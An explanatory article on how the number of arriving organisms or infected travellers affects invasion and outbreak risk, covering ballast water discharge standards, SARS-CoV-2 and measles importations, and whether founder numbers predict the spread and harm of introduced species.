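Cargo ships need weight low in the hull to stay stable. A ship pumps harbour water into its ballast tanks before it leaves and discharges it at its destination, along with any surviving organisms. The National Academies report that ballast can hold anything from microbes to fish 30 cm long, and that one tank contained 300 million cysts (resting stages) of toxic plankton. Ships discharge about 196 million metric tons of ballast water into US waters each year.

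Regulators first dealt with this by requiring ships to exchange their ballast water in the open ocean. Coastal species are unlikely to survive there, as are the ocean species that replace them once released in a harbour. The international rule, D-1, requires ships to exchange at least 95% of their ballast by volume. According to the National Academies, thorough exchange removes 88% to 99% of living coastal organisms on average.

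A percentage reduction does not limit the concentration of organisms that remains. If a tank starts with 10,000 animals per cubic metre, exchange might leave anywhere from 100 to 1,200. A concentration limit sets the same maximum for every tank, however many organisms it held at the start. Inspectors can enforce it by testing a sample, and manufacturers can design treatment equipment to meet a single figure for ships of any size.

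### The international limit

The Ballast Water Management Convention, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the UN agency for shipping) adopted in 2004, came into force in 2017. Its limit on concentration is called the D-2 standard. IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* describes a phased schedule under which the last ships had to comply by 8 September 2024. Most ships do so by treating their ballast water on board. The IMO lists these limits:

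| Living organisms | Limit |
|---|---|
| At least 50 micrometres in their smallest dimension | fewer than 10 per cubic metre |
| 10 to 50 micrometres | fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| Toxin-producing cholera bacteria | less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 ml |
| *Escherichia coli* | less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 ml |
| Intestinal enterococci | less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 ml |

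The top row covers most small animals and larvae, and the second mostly covers single-celled plankton. The three limits on bacteria are there to protect human health. (A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that grows into a visible colony in the laboratory.)

The units in the first two rows differ by a factor of a million, since a cubic metre contains a million millilitres. A ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres at just under the limit can release almost 100,000 of the larger organisms and almost 100 billion of the smaller ones. If all the ballast discharged in the United States were just under the limit, it would bring in nearly 2 billion larger organisms a year.

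A release of 100,000 organisms is far larger than the 10 to 100 founders that made the difference between failure and success in experiments, but those experiments counted one species in a small space, and a ballast tank may hold tens or hundreds of species. If the 100,000 organisms belong equally to 100 species, and the ship discharges them into a harbour of ten square kilometres with an average depth of ten metres, each species will have 1,000 individuals, or one per 100,000 cubic metres once the water has mixed. A single water flea in one of Gertzen and colleagues' lake enclosures was about 14,000 times as concentrated. If a species has to find a mate to reproduce, 1,000 animals this scattered may be less likely to establish a population than ten in an experimental tank.

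Dilution is not guaranteed, however. A few species usually dominate a real tank, so one of them might account for most of the 100,000. Currents can also hold a discharge together. The National Academies' *Sources of Variation Influencing the Probability of Invasion and Establishment* gives the example of one female crab carrying stored sperm, released into a lagoon with little tidal exchange. Her young could grow up close enough together to breed.

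The limit restricts the density of organisms in the discharge, but establishment depends on the number released and their density in the harbour. Two ships discharging organisms at the same density can both comply even though one releases a hundred times as much water, and so a hundred times as many organisms. The National Academies call this mismatch the central conceptual challenge in turning research on establishment into a discharge limit.

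### The National Research Council's review

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Coast Guard were both writing their own limits when they asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, for advice. They asked how well the available methods related concentration to risk, how regulators should use those methods, and how much risk remained under the limits that various authorities had already proposed. They did not ask the council to recommend a numeric limit.

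The committee replied in 2011 with the National Academies report *Assessing the Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Invasion Risk in Ballast Water*. It found that theory and data strongly support the view that a large cut in propagule pressure reduces invasions, all else being equal. But density is only one of scores of variables that the committee said affect the outcome, including the season and the condition of the organisms. The committee concluded that it could not determine the risk under existing limits with any certainty.

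The main obstacle was inadequate data. Records of invasions had built up over a century or more, mostly from chance finds and scattered research. Surveys of ballast water covered only months or a few years and often did not identify organisms to species. Nobody routinely measured both what ships released into a harbour and what later established there.

Ship traffic was not consistently related to the number of invaders. Across 17 US coastal ports, the number of invaders showed no strong relationship with either the number of ships carrying foreign ballast or the volume they discharged. In the Great Lakes, the result depended on how researchers grouped the data. One analysis found more invaders in decades with more shipping tonnage, while another, which used five-year intervals, found no clear trend. Estimates of risk per ship were also uncertain. In 2004, Drake and Lodge estimated 0.44 invasions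 per 1,000 ships, counting every introduced species regardless of how it arrived. In 2007, Costello and colleagues counted only animals introduced by ships and estimated 0.14 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 5.2.

The number of organisms may still matter despite these results, because concentrations vary widely between tanks and the committee found no evidence that any proxy used up to then was a reliable substitute for counting.

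It advised starting with a limit clearly stricter than exchange, such as D-2, and improving it as evidence came in. Experiments in large tanks would take three to five years. They would begin with species likely to establish from very few founders, such as fast-growing or asexual ones, so that any limit based on them would err on the side of caution. Meanwhile, researchers would sample ballast and new invasions for at least ten years in several estuaries, with San Francisco Bay, Chesapeake Bay and Tampa Bay as candidates.

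### Ways of deriving a limit

Most existing limits, including D-2, came from expert judgement and negotiation rather than from an establishment curve. Lee, Reusser and Frazier (2013), in *Approaches to setting organism-based ballast water discharge standards*, compared this method with six others for setting limits on the larger organisms. They recommended quantitative models instead, because it is hard to see how a group of experts has weighed the evidence.

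Whether a limit of zero detectable organisms is stricter than D-2 depends on the sampling. If an inspector finds nothing in one cubic metre of well-mixed water, the true concentration could still be as high as three organisms per cubic metre, since one such sample in 20 would be empty at that level. A discharge of 10,000 cubic metres could then contain 30,000 organisms.

Another proposal was to reduce invasions to the rate at which species would arrive without human help. If ballast water brings in one new species a year and one would arrive naturally each century, ships would have to release 99% fewer organisms. This calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to numbers, and it requires an estimate of the natural rate, which is uncertain. Lee and colleagues did not think the approach suitable for setting limits.

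Two kinds of model start from biology. Reaction–diffusion models combine how fast a population grows with how fast it spreads, and one version estimates growth rates from body size. Lee and colleagues also rejected these models. Population viability analysis, which conservationists use for endangered species, simulates births and deaths, but hardly anyone has measured birth and death rates for the species typical of ballast water. Lee and colleagues thought this method could be used to compare limits, but not yet to predict how many invasions each would allow.

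They also judged experiments unsuitable for setting a limit, although the National Research Council had made them its first priority. The council's committee acknowledged that the hardest step would be converting results from small tanks into a rule for whole ships.

### The per-capita method

Lee and colleagues most favoured a method that does not model individual species. In *Per capita invasion probabilities* (2013), Reusser, Lee and colleagues divide the number of species that invaded through ballast water each year by the number of organisms ships discharged each year. The result is the average chance that one discharged organism establishes a new introduced species. Multiplying this chance by the number of organisms a limit would allow gives a forecast of future invasions.

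Suppose ships discharge 20 million cubic metres of ballast water a year on some coast, with 500 larger organisms per cubic metre, and one new species establishes each year. That is one new species per 10 billion organisms. If the concentration fell to ten per cubic metre, the same ships would release 200 million organisms a year, and the forecast would be one new species every 50 years.

Reusser and colleagues calculated invasion rates for whole coasts, because a species that lands in one estuary and spreads to the next would otherwise count as two invasions. They predicted about one new species every 10 to 100 years under the D-2 limit for larger organisms, depending on the assumptions.

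The most important assumption is that invasions fall in proportion to arrivals. The limit in the example reduces arrivals 50-fold. If the species have low individual risks and Allee effects as strong as c = 2 in the establishment curve described earlier, invasions would fall about 2,500-fold. If c is 0.5, they would fall only about sevenfold, to one every seven years. The method also treats all organisms alike, so 1,000 individuals of one species count the same as ten individuals of each of 100 species. Lee and colleagues warn that it may underestimate invasions by asexual species, which can establish from very small numbers.

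The numerator and denominator of the fraction are also both uncertain. Undetected invaders make the risk per organism look too low. Of the more than 250 introduced species in California's tidal waters, only about 10% can be traced to ballast water alone, but it is a possible route for more than half, so the estimate could change fivefold depending on which species are counted.

An earlier version by Reusser, reviewed by the National Research Council, compared invasions from 1981 to 2006 with past arrivals estimated from ballast volumes for 2005 to 2007. It drew organism concentrations, which ranged over eight orders of magnitude, at random from samples of 354 ships. If ships discharged less water in the 1980s than in 2005, the calculation overstates past arrivals and understates the risk per organism. If ballast water exchange had reduced the concentrations before the ships were sampled,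 the error is in the opposite direction. The estimated risk per organism differed between ports by a factor of a thousand or more.

Gregory Ruiz, the committee's vice-chair, also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so the two sides in the disagreement over the method overlap. The committee thought the data were too poor to attach a probability to any particular limit. The forecast of one species every 10 to 100 years is better read as a rough indication that D-2 should help a great deal if ships meet it.

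### Compliance and results

Many ships do not meet the ballast water limits. A 2024 MarineLink article describes a study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the limits for bacteria and for organisms smaller than 50 micrometres, but almost half of the samples exceeded the limit for larger organisms. Performance did not improve over the period.

The seriousness of these failures depends on how far the ships exceeded the limit, since 11 organisms per cubic metre and 11,000 both count as failures. Some failures near the limit are due to chance in sampling, which cannot explain counts far above it. If a tank averages nine organisms per cubic metre, an inspector who samples one cubic metre has a 41% chance of finding ten or more. A tank that averages 12 would pass the same test 24% of the time.

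There seems to be no published study showing that invasions have fallen since ships began treating their ballast, and one would be surprising so soon. If a region used to gain one species from ballast every two years on average, and treatment has halved that rate, the chance of no new invasion in the two years after the September 2024 deadline would be 61%, compared with 37% if treatment had done nothing. Two years without an invasion would therefore be weak evidence that treatment works. Biologists may also take years to notice a new species, so some of those they find now will have arrived before treatment.

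Better evidence comes from older routes that closed altogether. Ships and trains once carried Atlantic oysters to the American Pacific coast, along with many other Atlantic species. Recorded invasions by that route stopped when the trade ended, and the same happened in France after imports of Japanese oysters ended. These cases support the general principle, but ending a trade is a much bigger change than reducing the number of organisms in each discharge.

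A Coast Guard review found that the 2012 American rule on ballast water treatment is likely to be worth its cost in the long term, with annual benefits exceeding annual costs by 2050. PRIA's *Coast Guard Reopens 2012 Ballast Water Rule Math* (2026) reports this finding in its summary of an official notice from June 2026. The benefits are projections of invasions avoided, not a measured decline in invasions.

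### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the Coast Guard set numeric limits for ballast water in 2012, and the EPA followed with limits in a permit that took effect in December 2013. The Congressional Research Service describes both sets of limits as consistent with the international convention.

The Vessel Incidental Discharge Act of December 2018 was meant to replace this overlapping system with national standards. It made the EPA responsible for the standards and the Coast Guard for the regulations to implement them. The EPA published its final rule on 9 October 2024, but in early December 2026 its *Commercial Vessel Discharge Standards* still listed interim requirements that apply until the Coast Guard finalizes its regulations. Ships therefore remain subject to the 2013 permit and the Coast Guard's existing ballast rules.

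The act also changes the basis for American limits. According to the EPA, its standards must reflect what technology can achieve, and it is not to consider effects on the receiving water. The standards must also be at least as strict as the 2013 permit, with limited exceptions. Even if better data on establishment showed that ten organisms per cubic metre is too many, the EPA would tighten the national standard under this approach only if treatment equipment could meet a lower limit. States can still petition for a review of a standard or for an emergency order, and request additional requirements for the Great Lakes.

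The international treatment requirement now applies to the ships the convention covers, with some flexibility. In 2024 the IMO approved interim guidance for ships that take on ballast in very muddy water (Maritime Professional, *Vessel Ballast Water Management*, 2024). It has also accepted a Danish proposal called the "same risk area". According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ballast water*, countries considering exemptions from treatment can agree to assess the risk for a small area of sea as a whole instead of for each shipping route. This makes most sense where currents already carry species between the ports, because ballast water then adds little to the arrivals.

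## Repeated importations in human epidemics

Epidemiologists can often come close to tracing an infection back to the traveller who brought the virus, because viral genomes mutate as they pass from person to person, whereas biologists can seldom trace a foreign mussel to the ship that brought its ancestors. A traveller who arrives infected counts as one founder, however many virus particles they carry, and everyone whose infection traces back to that traveller belongs to the founder's line. Most of these lines soon die out.

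### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. It depends on the virus, how many people are immune and how much people mix. *On the probability of strain invasion in endemic settings* (2019) gives the basic threshold: if R is 1 or less, every line of infection eventually dies out.

The spread of infection from an imported case is the birth-death process described earlier, with infections as births and recoveries as deaths. In its simplest form, when R is above 1, the chain of infections from one case dies out with probability 1/R. At R = 1.5, a single imported case therefore has a one in three chance of starting an outbreak.

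In *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026) simulated imported infections in a community where R was 2. One imported case led to an outbreak about 33% of the time, and six did so about 90% of the time. If each case independently had a 33% chance of starting an outbreak, six cases would lead to one 91% of the time, so the formula 1 − q^N fits well, where q is the chance that a single case fails to start an outbreak and N is the number of cases. An infected person doesn't need a mate to spread the infection, which removes one common cause of Allee effects.

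In the simplest model, a single case has a 50% chance of starting a sustained outbreak at R = 2. The chance is probably lower in the simulation because people who know they are infected pass on the virus much less, so undetected cases cause most of the infections. Such uneven transmission makes a chain of infections more likely to die out, even if the average number of infections per case stays the same.

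### When a few people cause most infections

Epidemiologists measure how unevenly cases transmit infection with the dispersion parameter, k. They usually assume that the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. A smaller k means that more cases infect nobody and a few infect many. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) used SARS as a prominent example and showed that uneven transmission makes outbreaks of new diseases rarer but more explosive when they occur.

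To find q, note that a case's line dies out only if the lines of all the people it infects die out. Averaging over the number of people infected gives

q = [1 + R(1 − q)/k]^(−k)

As before, the smallest solution is the correct one. The table shows the results for R = 1.5.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that infect nobody | 40% | 76% |
| Chance that one importation starts an outbreak | 33% | 7% |
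| Chance that at least one of five does | 87% | 30% |

With k at 0.1, it would take 29 importations to raise the chance of an outbreak to 87%. About a fifth as many lines survive as with the other value of k, but the average number of current cases per importation is the same, so each surviving line has about five times as many cases.

A k of 0.1 is realistic for the early COVID-19 pandemic. In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) used countries' reported numbers of imported and local cases to estimate k at about 0.1 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.2), so roughly 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. If countries missed many of the local cases that followed an importation, transmission would look more uneven than it was. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*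 gives similar estimates for related viruses, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

### Counting founders from a family tree

To count importations, researchers first sequence viruses from many patients at home and abroad. They arrange the genomes into a family tree, placing viruses that share recent mutations on neighbouring branches. Because mutations build up at a roughly steady rate, they can use the sample dates to estimate when each pair of branches split.

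They then use the samples' known locations to estimate where each ancestor was. They count an importation wherever the tree passes from a foreign ancestor to a domestic one. Suppose five British genomes share a British ancestor whose closest relatives are all Spanish. The five genomes count as one transmission lineage from one importation. If a Spanish branch separates three of the genomes from the other two, the five count as two lineages.

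This method tends to undercount importations. Two lineages may look like one if the travellers who brought them caught identical viruses in the same outbreak, or if nobody has sequenced the foreign virus that would have separated them. Many other lineages are never sequenced, especially those that die out after one or two cases. The tree therefore gives a minimum number of founders but cannot provide a reliable failure rate.

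### The first wave in Britain

In *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK*, du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021) applied this method to 50,887 genomes, including 26,181 from the UK. They identified 1,179 transmission lineages with at least two British genomes each. Another 1,650 British genomes belonged to no lineage. Some of these may come from imported cases that infected nobody else, but many would probably have joined a lineage if laboratories had sequenced more cases.

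The number of missing lineages could be very large, because the genomes covered only about 0.66% of UK infections up to early May 2020. If laboratories had sampled infections at random, a transmission chain of 100 infections would have had only a 14% chance of yielding the two genomes needed to count as a lineage.

The team estimated where the lineages came from by combining the number of travellers from each country with the number of infections there. About 33% came from Spain, 29% from France, 12% from Italy and 26% from elsewhere. The first importations most likely came from China or other parts of Asia, but these were few. The percentages are statistical estimates, and the team could not assign a particular lineage to a particular country.

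Most lineages (72%) had fewer than ten genomes. The eight largest accounted for more than a quarter of the British genomes, and researchers had detected all eight before the government announced a lockdown on 23 March. Larger lineages also lasted longer. By 1 June, more than 73% of lineages had not appeared in a sample for over four weeks, so they had either died out or become rare.

The epidemic therefore grew from many hundreds of founders at once. Du Plessis and colleagues estimate that 80% of the importations that started the detected lineages happened between 27 February and 30 March. On average, about 14 days passed between an importation and the collection of the first genome from its lineage.

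### Delta and Omicron

Sequencing was much more thorough by the time the Delta variant reached England in spring 2021. For *Context-specific emergence and growth of the SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant* (2022), McCrone, Hill and colleagues had genomes from roughly 40% to 60% of positive cases as the variant emerged. They found at least 1,458 introductions, about 57% of them from India.

England began requiring travellers from India to quarantine in hotels on 23 April. The share of detected importations from India that led to observable onward transmission fell from 37.7% in the three weeks before to 26.9% in the three weeks after. The share for other countries stayed at about 50%, so a general change in testing or behaviour is less likely to explain the fall. The quarantine seems to have prevented more than a quarter of the onward transmission chains that importations from India would otherwise have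 started. It came too late to stop the Delta wave, because about 84% of the Delta genomes in England descended from introductions before it began.

After that, Delta spread faster in places where local people mixed more, and the number of importations did not explain the differences in speed. The establishment curve predicts this for areas with many arrivals. Lancashire and Greater Manchester each received more than 2,000 introductions from elsewhere in England, so another thousand would hardly have changed the chance of an outbreak there.

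The Omicron variant arrived even more often. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) identified at least 6,455 importations into England by the end of January 2022. About 70% of these were each represented by a single English genome, but many of those could have led to undetected infections because the study used genomes from about 1% of confirmed cases.

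The first hundred Omicron importations added much more to the epidemic than the last thousand. Lineage-founding importations before mid-December made up about 6% of the total but led to about 80% of the reported infections. If cases double every three days, a lineage that arrives 15 days before another will be 32 times as large while both keep growing. Propagule pressure counts all arrivals equally, so it does not account for this effect of timing.

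### What travel limits can do

A travel limit reduces the number of founders. How much this helps depends on R and on how many founders remain. The table gives the chance that at least one importation starts an outbreak, for k = 0.1.

| Importations | R = 0.8 | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 30% | 59% |
| 50 | 0% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

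Cutting importations from 50 to five prevents most outbreaks at R = 1.1, but cutting them from 500 to 50 prevents almost none at R = 3. Even a 99% reduction in the UK's 1,179 known importations would have left about 12, and 12 ordinary importations have an 88% chance of starting an outbreak at R = 3.

When R is below 1, no outbreak can sustain itself, but fewer importations still mean fewer infections. If imported cases infect as many people as local ones do, each leads to an average of R/(1 − R) local infections, which is four at R = 0.8 and one at R = 0.5. Halving importations therefore halves local infections.

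When R is well above 1, travel limits mostly just delay the epidemic. If cases double every three days, admitting only a tenth as many infected travellers from the start delays the epidemic by about 3.3 doublings, or ten days. That may be long enough to prepare hospitals, and a longer delay may leave time to vaccinate people. The same limit has much less effect once local cases far outnumber imported ones. If 1,000 people catch the virus locally each day and ten arrive with it, closing the border removes only 1% of that day's new cases.

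Arino and colleagues simulated complete travel bans with R at 1.5 in both the source and the destination. Without a ban, an average of 49% of people in the destination caught the virus. A ban triggered by the first case detected there began on about day 73 and reduced infections by 73%. If authorities waited for 11 cases, the reduction was below 20%. Bans based on the first few cases in the source could begin within days and reduce infections by more than 98%. Arino and colleagues conclude that acting on local cases is almost always too late, but in their simulations an immediate response to the first one still helped considerably, although governments rarely close a border over one case.

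Less drastic measures achieved little unless they were strict. Testing travellers before departure hardly changed the size of the outbreak, because recently infected people test negative and travel anyway. Quarantine on arrival made a substantial difference only if it began early and prevented more than about 80% of transmission from travellers.

A ban on travel from selected countries also does not stop the virus from arriving through other countries. Britain restricted travel from southern Africa on 26 November 2021, four days after the first report of Omicron there. Tsui and colleagues estimate that six of the eight largest English lineages had already arrived by then. Omicron was also spreading in other countries with many flights to England, and importations kept growing roughly exponentially until mid-December. The restrictions may still have delayed the wave slightly, but the study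 did not estimate how many infections they prevented.

Some places kept COVID-19 out for a long time. Nunavut, in northern Canada, required travellers to spend two weeks in a hotel in the south before flying in, and it reported no cases until November 2020. Eleven of 25 Pacific island countries and territories had reported none by mid-February 2021. These places are isolated and have few points of entry, so they would have had fewer importations anyway. Arino and colleagues also credit local measures that kept R near or below 1, which let chains of infection from any missed cases die out.

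### Measles returns to the United States

Importations that were once nearly harmless can become dangerous, as with measles. The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning it no longer spread continuously there. Travellers kept bringing it in, but Undark (2026) reports that these cases rarely caused outbreaks because so many people were vaccinated.

The United States lost its measles elimination status on 17 November 2026. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports 5,412 infections so far that year, compared with a former average of about 180. The share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles had fallen from 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92% in 2025–26.

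A fall in vaccination coverage from 95% to 92% raises the share of unvaccinated children from 5% to 8%, an increase of 60%. Suppose a person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. With 95% of people immune, R, the average number of people each case infects, is 0.75, and each imported case leads to an average of three more before the chain of transmission ends. With 92% immune, R is 1.2, and some chains can keep growing. Immunity is also uneven, so R can be far above 1 in a community where many parents refuse vaccines, even if the national average is high.

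A rise in importations alone would not explain the measles outbreaks well. HealthDay's *Top CDC official says measles surge is the cost of doing business* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the cases in the outbreaks up to January 2026 came from abroad. The rest resulted from local spread, which border controls cannot stop.

A country loses its elimination status if the same strain circulates there for at least 12 months. This is in effect a definition of establishment, and applying it requires counting how many times the strain was introduced. One strain had caused large outbreaks in Texas, Utah and South Carolina, but it also circulated in Canada and Mexico, so it could have spread from state to state or entered the United States several times.

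Researchers sequenced whole measles genomes to test whether outbreaks were linked by continuous transmission or came from separate importations. KFF Health News reports that the virus gains a mutation only once every two to four transmissions, so closely related cases can have identical genomes. ProPublica found that viruses from Texas and Utah shared the same five distinctive mutations, which suggests a recent common ancestor. But nobody had published whole genomes from Mexico or Ontario, so that ancestor could have circulated abroad. The Pan American Health Organization, which decides on elimination status in the region, nevertheless concluded in November 2026 that continuous transmission had resumed.

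### Immunity and changing behaviour

The comparison with introduced species has limits. People who recover from an infection are often immune for a time, so an epidemic reduces its own R as it grows. A virus can infect half a city and then disappear because too few susceptible people remain. An introduced animal can also exhaust its food, but a population that has grown to thousands is usually much less likely to die out than one that has just arrived.

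Immunity can also make a place that suits a virus one month unsuitable the next. Tsui and colleagues observed onward transmission from only about 25% of the Omicron importations that arrived in England after Christmas 2021. Growing immunity may be one reason, though the latest arrivals also had less time to lead to a second sequenced case before the study period ended.

People also respond to news of an outbreak by staying at home, getting vaccinated or obeying a lockdown, all of which can reduce R within weeks. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* points out that superspreading requires an opportunity, such as a crowded room, as well as a highly infectious person. Both R and k are therefore partly under human control. If 10% of cases cause 80% of infections and a ban on gatherings prevents all of those infections, R falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and the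 chains of infection started by new arrivals die out, however many people arrive.

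## Whether numbers also predict spread and harm

An introduced species that establishes does not necessarily spread or cause harm. One species may never leave the park where people released it, while another may spread across a continent and do little damage. The number of founders could therefore affect whether a species establishes without affecting how far it spreads or how much harm it does.

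Kumschick, Bacher and Blackburn (2012), in *What determines the impact of alien birds and mammals in Europe?*, use a formula that Parker and colleagues proposed in 1999:

total impact = range × abundance × effect per individual

Range is the area the species occupies, and abundance is its average density there. Suppose an introduced goose species occupies 1,000 square kilometres at a density of five birds per square kilometre, and each goose eats 20 euros' worth of crops a year. The damage is 100,000 euros a year. Releasing more geese might increase their range or density, but it would not make each goose eat more.

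### How extra founders could matter later

The simplest possibility is that a larger group reaches damaging numbers sooner. Ricciardi and colleagues add that native species then have less time to adapt. An experiment with brown anole lizards on nine small islands, *Propagule size and sex ratio influence colonisation dynamics*, suggests that the advantage of a larger group can last several years. By the third breeding season, lizards produced more young per head on the islands that had received more founders.

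More releases can also mean more entry points. Ten populations that each spread at the same speed cover ten times the area of one, until their ranges meet. Frequent releases make it more likely that some founders arrive just after a disturbance has removed native competitors.

New arrivals can bring genetic variety, which may let a species live in places it could not tolerate before.

Finally, a steady supply of new arrivals can maintain a population that would otherwise die out. Domestic dogs and cats breed with wild relatives, and Ricciardi and colleagues cite cases in which repeated releases eroded the genetic identity of native canids and wildcats, even where the native animals were more numerous. They also describe models in which several introduced populations of a habitat-altering species die out, but each changes the habitat a little more first. In both cases, harm depends directly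 on the rate of arrival and can occur even if the species never establishes.

### Why an early advantage can fade

A head start is worth less as a population fills its habitat. Suppose an island can support 10,000 animals of some species, and a small population there doubles every year. In the standard model of crowding, growth slows as the population approaches that limit:

N(t) = K / [1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)]

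where N₀ is the number of founders, K is the limit, r is the growth rate without crowding and t is the time since release.

| Years since release | 10 founders | 100 founders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 2,440 |
| 10 | 5,060 | 9,120 |
| 15 | 9,700 | 9,970 |

The larger group is about 3.3 years ahead at first, but after 15 years the two populations are almost the same size. The relative difference in their ranges also shrinks. If both populations expand by 5 km a year in every direction, the larger group's lead is about 17 km. Its range covers 77% more area when the other population has spread 50 km, but only 7% more when the other has spread 500 km.

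Cassey and colleagues found that numbers matter most for establishment in the range of 10 to 100 individuals. A population that has grown to thousands is above that range, whatever size it started at.

Studies of spread and harm face another problem, because they usually compare only species that established. Suppose half of all species suit a place well, and each of their founders has a 20% chance of success. The other half suit it badly, and each of their founders has a 1% chance. If people release ten founders of each species, about nine in ten of the species that establish will be well suited. If people release 200 of each, only a little over half will be, because most of the poorly suited species will establish too. If well-suited species spread further, established species with few founders will tend to have larger ranges than those with many, even though extra founders do nothing to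 slow spread.

### The ranges of introduced birds

*Determinants of geographical range sizes* (Duncan, Blackburn and Veltman, 1999) covers the 34 bird species that had established in New Zealand. Species introduced more often and in greater numbers had larger ranges there. So did fast-breeding species, species whose preferred habitat was widespread, and species that migrate in part of their native range. Time since introduction made no difference.

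The result for time matters because the larger introductions to New Zealand tended to come earlier. *Factors Affecting the Release, Establishment and Spread of Introduced Birds* (Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey 2006) gives a later and fuller list, in which the median year of first release was 1864 for species with more than 100 birds released and 1871 for those with 20 or fewer. The extra seven years could have given the first group larger ranges for a while, but they are unlikely to explain the pattern, because most introduced birds had spread to nearly their present limits by the early 1900s.

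Bird species with more founders were also released at more sites, so the relationship could reflect more entry points rather than larger founding groups.

Duncan and colleagues call the result unexpected, and a simple head start should have faded by now. They suggest that competition preserved the early advantage. A species with many founders at many sites could take a larger share of food or space early on, and so grow faster and arrive first at each new place. The relationship was strongest among closely related species, which are most likely to need the same resources. This fits their explanation, but they also report that introduced birds in Australia show no such relationship.

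The New Zealand data also contain little information about very small groups. Only one of the 62 species with 20 or fewer birds released became established, compared with seven of 23 with 21 to 100 birds and 20 of 27 with more than 100. Range can be studied only in species that established, and most of those had therefore started with more than 100 birds.

Evans, Kumschick and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying the factors that determine the severity and type of alien bird*, report that a 2016 global analysis by Dyer and colleagues found larger ranges among birds that people had introduced more often. Species that had been resident for longer also had larger ranges, unlike in New Zealand. But total worldwide range is a poor measure of spread, because a bird that establishes in 20 countries will have a larger total range than one that establishes in two, even if none of its populations moves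 far from where it started.

### Genetic variety and the Argentine ant

European green crabs had lived on the Atlantic coast of North America for many years before they suddenly spread north into colder water. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute this to further introductions in ballast water, which added genetic variety to the existing population. Canary grass from several parts of Europe similarly gained the ability to invade a wider area of North American wetlands. Simberloff writes that molecular evidence of such changes exists for a few species, and that this process may explain why some invaders stay in one place for a long time before spreading.

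More genetic variety can also be a disadvantage. New arrivals may dilute genes suited to local conditions, and in one well-known case a lack of variety seems to have helped.

The Argentine ant has displaced native ants across much of coastal California. Its colonies in Argentina often fight each other, but in California workers and queens move freely between nests. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) describes a single "supercolony" stretching from San Diego to Ukiah, north of San Francisco.

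Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues (2000), in *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species*, traced this behaviour to the ants' low genetic diversity. Ants recognise nestmates by partly inherited chemical cues. If a few founders bring little genetic variety, their descendants smell alike and treat each other as nestmates. They put less effort into defending territory, so they can live at high densities and overwhelm other species.

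A small founding group may have increased the harm the Argentine ant eventually caused, although it would have made establishment less likely. A second introduction from another source might have slowed the invasion by creating a rival supercolony. Europe has two genetically and behaviourally distinct Argentine ant supercolonies, which *Divide and conquer* attributes to separate introductions from different parts of the native range.

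But reduced fighting cannot explain every invasive ant's success. *Brachymyrmex patagonicus*, the invasive species studied in *Divide and conquer*, reaches high densities even though its colonies remain separate and hostile. The Argentine ant's success also varies between supercolonies. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) compared one very successful supercolony in Japan with three less successful ones and linked the difference to the range of foods they ate. Biologists have also proposed another origin for the supercolonies, so the loss of variety is a leading but unsettled explanation.

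### Direct tests of harm

When Ricciardi and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2011, they knew of no study of how propagule pressure affects ecological harm, so they made several comparisons themselves.

The first comparison covered hoofed mammals introduced to New Zealand, such as deer and goats. The number of animals released did not predict whether a species had a high or low impact. Red deer, the most damaging species, had also received the greatest introduction effort, but one species is not enough to show a trend. New Zealand has few introduced hoofed mammals, so the analysis could have detected only a strong relationship.

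In the second comparison, of foreign fish in the Great Lakes, six of the nine species that people had repeatedly stocked were linked to declines in native species, compared with four of the 16 that nobody had stocked. The reported P value was 0.053, meaning that if stocking made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 5% of the time. Including results at least as unlikely in the opposite direction raises the figure to about 9%.

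Even a clearer statistical result would have been hard to interpret, because most of the stocked species were salmonids, the family that includes salmon and trout. Many salmonids are large predators that might harm native fish however they arrived. To separate the effect of stocking from the effects of diet and body size, researchers would need to compare stocked and unstocked species that are similar in both traits.

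In the Great Lakes, by contrast, the number of harmful arrivals did not follow the amount of shipping, even though ships brought most of the species that invaded in the half century before the review. Most of the harmful species, including the zebra mussel and the round goby, came from the region of the Black, Azov and Caspian Seas. Biologists discovered them in the lakes between the mid-1980s and late 1990s, up to two decades after shipping peaked. Ricciardi and colleagues think it unlikely that they arrived earlier and went unnoticed, because they breed fast and are easy to see. The native species had no evolutionary experience of anything like these invaders. Ricciardi and colleagues conclude that where the founders come from matters at least as much as how many arrive.

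The number of species introduced is a better guide to total harm than the number of founders per species. Across aquatic systems, the number of invaders that cause severe declines rises linearly with the number of introduced species, after allowing for the size of the area. A lake that receives twice as many foreign species should therefore have about twice as many harmful ones. This effect of colonization pressure would occur even if the number of founders per species had no effect on harm.

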